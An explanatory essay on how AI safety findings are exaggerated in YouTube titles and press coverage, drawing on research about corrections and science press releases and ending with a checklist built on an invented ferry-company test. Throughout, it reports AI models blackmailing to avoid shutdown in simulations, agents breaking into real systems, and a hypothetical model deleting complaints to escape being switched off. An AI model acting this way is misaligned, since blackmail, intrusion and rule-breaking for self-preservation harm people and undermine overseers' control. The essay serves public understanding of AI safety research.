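Cal Newport, the computer scientist who argued that Claude Mythos Preview was not "terrifying", has also discussed the blackmail test on his podcast. A listener who had been sent an article about the test asked how not to be scared. Newport replied that a language model guesses which word comes next, and that the testers had given Claude a long story with an obvious ending, which it finished. He described about 95% of Anthropic's "scare stories" as "fan fiction".

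Newport's explanation has some support, since it resembles the researchers' own worry about Chekhov's gun. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks Claude was secretly afraid of dying, but it doesn't show that the finding was invented, because the model did write the threat.

Philip also starts from the premise that models predict text and probably want nothing, but he reaches a different conclusion. He argues that if a model predicts blackmail and has access to someone's email, its lack of desire will not protect that person. He quotes a footnote in which Anthropic says that harmful behaviour would count as misalignment even if the model were only playing a role.

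The break-ins of 2026 support Philip on this point because Claude Mythos 5 attacked computers that belonged to real people, though it may have been following a story about a hacking exercise.

In Iowa PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), a television interview from 26 June, Newport argued more broadly that leaders of AI companies were misleading people by warning of catastrophe from their own products. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't confirm any forecast of catastrophe, and executives may still benefit from frightening people. But anyone who took the interview to mean that reports of uncontrolled AI were only publicity would have misjudged the attack.

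### Adding other views instead of correcting

Hank Green responded to concern about the sponsored episode by pointing to the range of views on his personal channel, where he had spoken for an hour with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critical essay describes Green as "gushing" over Soares, though its author also noticed him asking questions that Soares did not seem to like or have answers for.

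He also interviewed Newport. According to a summary in *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, Green opens the video by listing his concerns, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence. He worried most that a few companies could shape how billions of people understand the world. Newport then argued that the largest models, which he compared to Formula 1 cars, were a poor business and that smaller, specialised models were the future.

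A viewer who watched both interviews would have learned that informed people disagree about AI, but not whether the SciShow episode got the bioweapons tests right, since neither guest was there to check it. Interviews are a good way to balance opinions, but someone still has to correct the facts. The interviews also reach a different audience, because SciShow viewers do not necessarily follow Green's personal channel.

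Green paused that channel in August 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Green, who has more than 12 million followers across social media, had apologised for his use of AI after fans accused him of making videos with it. He denied that AI had written his scripts but admitted that he increasingly relied on it for research.

### Why people keep using a claim after someone corrects it

People can remember a correction, accept it and still use the original claim when they reason about what happened. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

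In the best-known experiments, from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants still mentioned the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire, such as why there was so much smoke. Participants relied on the paint and gas less if the reports gave evidence of another cause, such as arson.

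The usual explanation is that a bare denial leaves a gap in the story. Someone who hears that Claude did not blackmail anyone to save its life still wants to know why it wrote the threat. A correction can fill that gap by explaining that researchers closed off its other options, and that it never made the threat when they removed the pressure. Yuval Noah Harari's retelling of the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker fits this pattern. In autumn 2024 he was still leaving out the researchers' help, long after the Alignment Research Center had published the details. He may never have seen the correction, though, in which case the problem was its reach.

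Researchers have pooled the results of many such experiments in meta-analyses. They often express the difference between two groups as d, the gap between the groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Meta-analysis | What it combined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), *Debunking* | 52 samples, 6,878 people | Correction reduced belief by d = 1.14 to 1.33, but corrected people still believed the claim more than people who never heard it, by d = 0.75 to 1.06 |
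| Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* | 32 studies, 6,527 people | A small remaining influence, r = −0.05 (about d = 0.1) |
| Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), *Fact-Checking* | 30 studies of political claims, 20,963 people | Fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by d = 0.29 |

The first two results differ greatly. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that the average person who has read a correction still believes the claim more strongly than 77% to 86% of people who never heard it. Walter and Tukachinsky's figures put this at about 54%, close to the 50% expected if the claim had no remaining influence. The two analyses used different sets of experiments, and experiments about invented events, which participants know nothing else about, may not resemble a controversy about AI. The evidence suggests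 that some influence can remain, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how much.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the person who had made the false claim, and worse after a delay, after repetition or when the original source had seemed credible. A SciShow viewer would therefore probably find a correction from SciShow more persuasive than one from Brown. The blackmail story is hard to correct because many outlets had repeated it for months and it came from a company's own researchers.

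Chan and colleagues found that corrections were less effective when people had thought of their own reasons to believe the claim. Reaction videos encourage people to think of such reasons. Asmongold, for example, explained the models' behaviour by comparing it with his own, and viewers who followed his reasoning may keep that explanation after they learn that the employee was fictional.

*How effective are TikTok misinformation debunking videos?* (Bhargava, MacDonald and colleagues, 2023) tested short video corrections by showing 1,169 people a misleading TikTok video, a correction or both. The corrections reduced belief in the specific false claim, but there was only modest evidence that they helped people distinguish other true videos on the subject from false ones. A debunking video about the blackmail test might therefore correct what viewers believe about Claude but do little to help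 them judge the next alarming title.

The largest recent study of crowd-written corrections examines Community Notes, which X users write under misleading posts. X displays a note if users who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts and estimated that, after a note appeared, reposts were about 46% lower and views about 14% lower than they would have been without it. Over the whole life of a post, the reductions were only about 11% and 6%, because much of the activity happened before the note appeared.

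On those averages, a note under ControlAI's clip of Daisy McGregor would have prevented about 220,000 of its 3.7 million views. It could still have helped the people who saw the clip by telling them that it combined two simulated tests from 2025. The study measured how far posts spread, not what readers believed. YouTube announced a trial of similar notes in June 2024, beginning in the United States. Unlike a one-sentence post, a half-hour video may need several notes, each at the right moment.

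### What a creator can change after publishing

YouTube lets creators change a video's title, thumbnail and description without losing its views, comments or web address. They can also cut a passage, but they can't replace the file with a corrected version. A creator who wants to re-record a sentence has to upload a new video, which starts at zero views, and the old one keeps circulating unless they take it down.

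According to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026), a video about stars on Hank Green's personal channel contained a graphic showing how a sphere's volume grows with its radius. The graphic appeared to be AI-generated, and its arithmetic was wrong. Green apologised, explained that he had been in a hurry and had found it online, and cut that part of the video in July 2026. The cut kept the error from later viewers, but people who had already watched would learn of it only if they came across his apology.

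A comment under the video is easier to add. The Daily Dot reported that SciShow's producer used one after knitters complained about an earlier episode. Species used a pinned comment to report that the newest Claude model had a blackmail rate of 0%. Comments leave the error in place, and many viewers never scroll down to them. In 2022 YouTube introduced a more visible option, a notice that can appear during the video if the creator lists corrections with their times in the description. Neither option reaches people who only see the title.

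Creators also need their audience to believe them. A week after the graphic, viewers noticed Green saying "I appreciate the pushback" in another video and suspected that he was reading a chatbot's reply. He said on X that he had improvised the line, then deleted the post when people didn't accept the explanation. He later gave a longer account on Reddit and published a policy that AI would never be a source or write his scripts. By then, critics had reopened the knitting dispute and were asking whether AI had written that episode too. Plagiarism Today observed that people forgive human mistakes more easily than AI mistakes.

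### What researchers and laboratories can do

Researchers have the most influence when they write the first summary, before anyone makes a video. A company could describe the warehouse test as "The model falsified the log in 80 of 100 runs under pressure, and in 1 of 100 without it." A reporter who copies that sentence includes the comparison. If the comparison is on page 60 of a system card, each reporter and presenter has to find it. The same applies to awkward details of the method. The Alignment Research Center's debit card and false name would have been harder to leave out of the TaskRabbit story if OpenAI's system card had mentioned them.

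Corrections also need to be fast, since most reposts on X happen before a note appears. A team that expects headlines can publish answers to the obvious questions alongside the study. For the blackmail study, these questions would include how many prompts the researchers tried and what happened in the control runs. Aengus Lynch answered the first question frankly on X, but anyone who read only Anthropic's announcement would have missed his answer.

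After a video is published, researchers can ask its creator for a specific change. "Your title says that an AI tried to kill someone, and this was a simulation" is easier to act on than a complaint about sensationalism. Drew Spartz changed the title of the Species video after publication to make it more dramatic, so creators can also make a title less dramatic. A new title helps only the people who see it from then on, so researchers have reason to ask in the first few days. If the creator refuses, the researcher can reply in public, and viewers have less reason to reject the criticism if the reply also accepts the accurate parts of the video.

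People may also distrust a correction from an AI company because they suspect its motives. If Anthropic calls a video exaggerated, it may seem to be protecting its product, and if it says a danger is real, critics may call that marketing. Confirmation from an outside evaluator such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute would help in both cases. It would also help if companies corrected reassuring mistakes, such as a newspaper report that Claude no longer blackmails anyone at all, as readily as alarming ones.

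## Can a title be accurate and still get views?

A creator who tones down a title risks losing viewers. Studies of press releases suggest that cautious wording loses less attention than publicists tend to fear, though a large study of posts on X found a small loss. Some people in AI safety think alarm is justified anyway.

### The case for alarm

Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that creators are a good way to reach people. The gap looks smaller in polls. Most American voters in the 2023 YouGov poll already wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. But people can know that experts are worried without knowing what models have done, and a title that misreports an experiment doesn't teach them that.

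Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research told the video-makers in Berkeley that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems) mean nothing to people outside the field. He practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that "I think we might all die" made them ask for more. That sentence is as alarming as most thumbnails, but the hedges "I think" and "might" did not put people off. However, Ladish was there to answer their next question, whereas most people who see a thumbnail never hear the explanation.

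Fair Observer's *Does AI Know It Exists — Or Just Know It's Being Watched?* (2026) defends the YouTuber Matthew Berman against the charge that his clickbait is intellectually dishonest. It blames an attention economy in which provocation does better than nuance. That may explain why presenters exaggerate, but they still choose their titles, and the excuse is weak without evidence that nuanced titles would lose them many views.

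Others argue that if AI could end civilisation, one misleading word may seem acceptable to get people to act. According to the Inquirer, some of the groups recruiting creators want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, and others want people to realise that time may be running out. The newspaper also reports, without citing a survey, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Even if the groups are right about the danger, that justifies frightening titles better than false ones. A frightening title can be accurate, such as one reporting that a leading researcher puts the chance of extinction above 10%. But a title claiming that an AI tried to kill an employee misreports one experiment, and sceptics who notice the mistake have an easy reason to dismiss everything else.

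Alarming messages should also include something people can do. After Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not answered the most important question: what people are supposed to do about the danger.

A strong title may bring people to a careful video. Messinger and Floyd chose what they called a "juicy news story" about Grok partly as "an excuse" to discuss less familiar risks. *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* explains that the group opened its channel with a story because strangers might need to trust the makers before watching a video on why AI might be an existential risk. One commenter had the opposite intuition, that a story making specific predictions requires more trust than an abstract argument that states its assumptions.

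A video can correct a misleading title only for people who watch it. Most impressions never lead to a click, so the title has to be accurate by itself.

### Trust, fatigue and present harms

The most common objection is that exaggeration erodes trust. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* cites Covid-19 coverage in which many news organisations reported with authority that masks were unnecessary, without saying how little scientists knew. When the advice changed, the reversal contributed to distrust of both science and journalism. Similarly, a viewer who learns that the "murdered" employee never existed may also doubt the true report that AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

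A commenter on the forum discussion *Clickbait Soapboxing* said his rule was "once clickbait, always clickbait", with an exception for writers who admit that they are simplifying. Another replied that the forum's most popular posts were also clickbait, in the forum's own jargon. A third disagreed and found those titles bland. Trust may therefore depend on whether the audience recognises a title as exaggerated. No study discussed here has followed viewers of AI videos for long enough to measure the loss of trust.

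Repetition could also wear people out. Social Discovery's *Species*, a page of channel statistics, lists "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown" in October 2025 and "It Begins: An AI Tried to Escape The Lab" in March 2026. Regular viewers may notice the repetition. But people were still paying attention in September 2026. Fortune (2026) counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon. His post got far more views than theirs, though views don't show whether people believed him.

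Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, is concerned about AI's present harms. She told the Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps, the industry as well as the safety movement, has polarised the field and weakened policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the broader argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the pace of development then made people worry. It concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

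In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce readers' concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these experiments leave open whether such talk shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hickok's objection is about policymakers, so experiments on individual readers don't refute it.

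A harsher accusation is that alarm leads to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI and other industry insiders blamed "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The posts show an interest in the subject, but they aren't evidence that the book caused the attack, or of any effect of video titles.

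### Would laboratories publish less?

In May 2025, five days after Anthropic released the Claude Opus 4 system card, Goldman asked in Fortune whether being so open would backfire. Besides the blackmail, the card described a test in which the model alerted the authorities to "unethical" use. Critics on social media attacked Anthropic for this "ratting", and some said the behavior would make users distrust the model. Michael Gerstenhaber, who leads Anthropic's AI platform product, had told her before the launch that publishing safety standards was meant to push other companies to improve. Goldman feared that other companies would see the backlash and disclose less.

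Her two main examples can't show that this happened. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without one both came before the headlines about Claude, so the companies must have had other reasons. In the same month as the backlash, OpenAI launched a website about how it tests its models.

Anthropic kept publishing after the coverage. It released the larger blackmail study a month later, and in July 2026 it disclosed break-ins that two of the affected organisations had not noticed. But the argument that coverage discourages publication is hard to test, because there is no public record when a company decides not to publish a result. Companies may also benefit from the attention that some disclosures bring, as critics who call them marketing suspect.

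Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that the people who need this information are a small minority "trying to keep track of the roller coaster ride we're on". If he is right, a company that published less to avoid bad headlines would mainly withhold information from the researchers best able to correct those headlines.

### How far exaggeration begins in the press release

Nobody has systematically compared AI laboratories' announcements with the resulting videos, but researchers at Cardiff University have made a similar comparison for health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and 668 news stories. The researchers counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.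 For example, a release might say that wine causes cancer when the paper reported only that wine drinkers have more cancer.

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases containing it, 2011 | News stories exaggerated if the release was / was not, 2011 | The same, 2014–15 |
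|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Animal result applied to people | 36% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

The 2011 figures imply that roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed a press release that already contained the exaggeration. In the rest, reporters added it. The pattern held in the later sample for causal claims and animal studies but disappeared for advice, perhaps because the coding also counted harmless additions, such as a warning not to eat too much chocolate. Neither study was an experiment, so some reporters might have exaggerated regardless of what the release said. Still, reporters read releases before they write, so they plausibly pick up the wording.

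Press offices can change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases overstated causation less often after the 2014 study of health news appeared, although other pressures may have contributed.

### Does caution cost coverage?

Publicists exaggerate partly because they expect more coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also seven points for advice and for animal research. None of these gaps was statistically significant, but a modest benefit could easily go undetected in samples this size. Bratton and colleagues found no significant benefit when they repeated the study, but they cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times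 as likely to get coverage.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine British press offices. Before each of 312 press releases went out, the researchers suggested more accurate headlines and main claims, a sentence about whether the study being publicised could establish cause, both changes, or only a trivial change of wording. The press offices could refuse the suggestions, and the researchers then counted the resulting news stories.

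Releases got coverage 55% of the time whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims. The figure was 53% with a suggested statement about cause and 56% without. The trial was a weaker test than it sounds, however, because the two groups of headlines hardly differed. Many press offices were already being careful, and about 70% of headlines on observational studies were suitably cautious without the researchers' help, compared with 76% with it.

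Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases as journalists received them. Those with an explicit caveat about cause got more coverage (66% compared with 52%), but the releases were not randomly assigned in this comparison, and better studies may have had more careful press officers. Most news stories left out the caveat even when the release had one, but 20% included one, compared with fewer than 1% when the release did not.

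*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers judged researchers to be more cautious when a story included a caveat, but were just as interested in the story. In a mock newsroom, journalism students were no less likely to choose press releases with caveats or qualified headlines.

Expressing uncertainty seems to make posts about research spread less on social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 2 million tweets about research for *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*. Among tweets from the same person, those that were one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer retweets. In an experiment with 292 people, participants were also slightly less willing to share uncertain messages (d = 0.22) and trusted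 them less (d = 0.39).

The experiment did not compare exaggeration with accuracy, though. In one pair of messages, the confident version said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" a probiotic's benefit, and the uncertain version said that it "might potentially" help. Participants never saw a plain statement of the result, which would fall between the two. Earlier research that Stavrova and colleagues review found that stating uncertainty in numbers damaged trust less than using words like "might". Title writers can therefore try a figure such as "1 in 5" before using "may".

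The closest study to the problem of leaving "in a simulation" out of a title is about Alzheimer's research. *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* (Triunfol and Gouveia, 2021) examined 623 papers on experiments with mice, of which 218 did not mention mice in the title. Those 218 papers got an average of 18.8 tweets each, compared with 9.7 for the others. Only 10% of news headlines about them mentioned mice, compared with 46% for the others. Much of the difference in headlines came from one website that copied paper titles word for word, and without those copies the figures were 14% and 20%. The papers that left mice out of the title may also have reported more exciting results, so the omission may not have caused the extra tweets, but it probably didn't reduce them.

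### From universities to AI laboratories

Reporters and presenters use a laboratory's blog post much as they use a university press release, so its wording probably spreads in the same way. News coverage is most likely to mention the invented setting and the comparison if the laboratory puts them in its headline, though the mouse study suggests that many writers will still leave them out.

The Cardiff researchers could check a release against a paper that outside experts had reviewed. This check works less well for a post about a system card, because a laboratory usually writes both and no journal has reviewed the card. A post could therefore agree with a card that was exaggerated or too reassuring.

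The results on coverage also need adjusting before they are applied to AI safety research. About half of the university releases got no news stories, whereas a well-known laboratory that reports blackmail or a break-in can expect many, so it has little coverage to lose by including caveats. The results are a poorer guide to YouTube titles, because viewers rather than editors choose the videos. The studies of tweets are closer to that situation, and they give some reason to expect that caveats reduce views.

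### Six questions to ask about a title

Viewers and creators can use the same six questions to check a title. The answers in the table below come from an invented example.

A developer puts a model in charge of complaints at a fictional ferry company and instructs it to reply to each complaint before deleting it. The manager then writes in an email that the company will switch the model off if more than ten complaints are open at the end of the day. Thirty are open, and the model cannot answer any until the next morning. In 46 of 200 runs, it deletes twenty complaints.

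| Question | Answer for the ferry test |
|---|---|
| What did the researchers test? | How often the model broke a rule under pressure, which is a propensity and not a capability |
| Was the setting real or invented? | Invented, with no real passengers or complaints |
| How often did it happen? | In 46 of 200 runs, or 23% (95% confidence interval about 18% to 29%) |
| Compared with what? | 2 of 200 runs, or 1%, when the email did not threaten to switch the model off |
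| Who says so? | The developer, in its system card; an outside evaluator got 18 of 100 with its own version of the test |
| What has changed since? | The developer's next model did it in 3 of 200 runs; nobody has reported a case in real use |

No title can answer all six questions, but a good one doesn't suggest a wrong answer to any of them. The first two matter most because people who never click see only the title and thumbnail. Viewers can look for the remaining answers in the opening minute, the description and the linked sources, but they can't check those answers if the video names no source.

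A title such as "AI 'Wanted to Survive', Says Expert" can quote someone accurately and still mislead, because readers may not distinguish a quoted claim from a reported fact. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* describes press officers who saw quotations as a place for elaboration and things other than facts. Fiona Fox, the director of Britain's Science Media Centre, told a public inquiry into the press that "quotation marks should not be used to dress up overstatement".

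Under this check, the October 2025 Species title has two problems. "Literally" suggests a real setting, and "An AI" hides how much the models differed. But the title probably belongs to the blackmail video, and if so, the video's published source list does help viewers find out who made the claims.

### Three titles for one finding

| | Title | Thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | "AI DESTROYS Evidence to Save Itself" | A red-eyed robot shredding papers in front of a photograph of a ferry, with the word "CAUGHT" |
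| Accurate but dull | "Complaint Deletion Under Shutdown Threat in a Simulated Ferry Company (n = 200)" | A bar chart copied from the system card |
| Accurate and interesting | "An AI Faced Shutdown in a Test. About 1 in 5 Times, It Cheated" | An inbox with a gap in it, the figures "30 → 10" and the word "SIMULATION" |

In the misleading title, "destroys" makes the behavior sound habitual, but the model left the complaints alone in most runs. "Evidence" suggests a crime. "To save itself" states a motive that the test didn't establish. The comparison shows that the threat mattered, but the model may have treated the limit of ten as its most important instruction without any wish to survive. The photograph of a ferry suggests real passengers, the robot suggests malice, and "caught" implies that the model was acting in secret.

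The dull title would pass the check, and researchers searching for the study might appreciate it. Other people would have little reason to click, since "n = 200" means nothing to most of them, the title leaves no question they would want answered, and nobody could read the chart's labels on a phone.

The interesting title includes the condition "faced shutdown" without presenting it as a motive. Even people who never click can see from "in a test" that this was an experiment. "About 1 in 5" fits both the developer's 23% and the outside evaluator's 18%, while "nearly 1 in 4" would fit only the higher figure. The number also conveys uncertainty without "might". "Cheated" is fair because the model broke an explicit rule to meet a target, but "lied" would not be, since it made no false statement. The title creates curiosity by leaving out how the model cheated, and the thumbnail gives only a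 clue. The label "SIMULATION" has to be large enough to read on a phone.

The title leaves out the 1% from the comparison, so the narrator should give that figure within the first 30 seconds. The narrator should also mention the newer model without overstating its result. A title like "AI Companies Have Fixed the Cheating Problem" would be as misleading as the robot, because 3 in 200 is one developer's result in one scenario.

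After ruling out misleading titles and thumbnails, a creator can use YouTube's comparison tool to choose among accurate ones. Ruling them out comes first because the tool doesn't screen out a false title that keeps people watching. In *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the channel's team describes running tests for about six hours, since the numbers often shift between the third hour and the sixth. The team usually changes titles and thumbnails at different times to tell which one made the difference, and tries more varied versions when a video does badly. A creator with the ferry story could test "cheated" against "broke the rules" in the title, then a thumbnail of the inbox against one of the manager's email.
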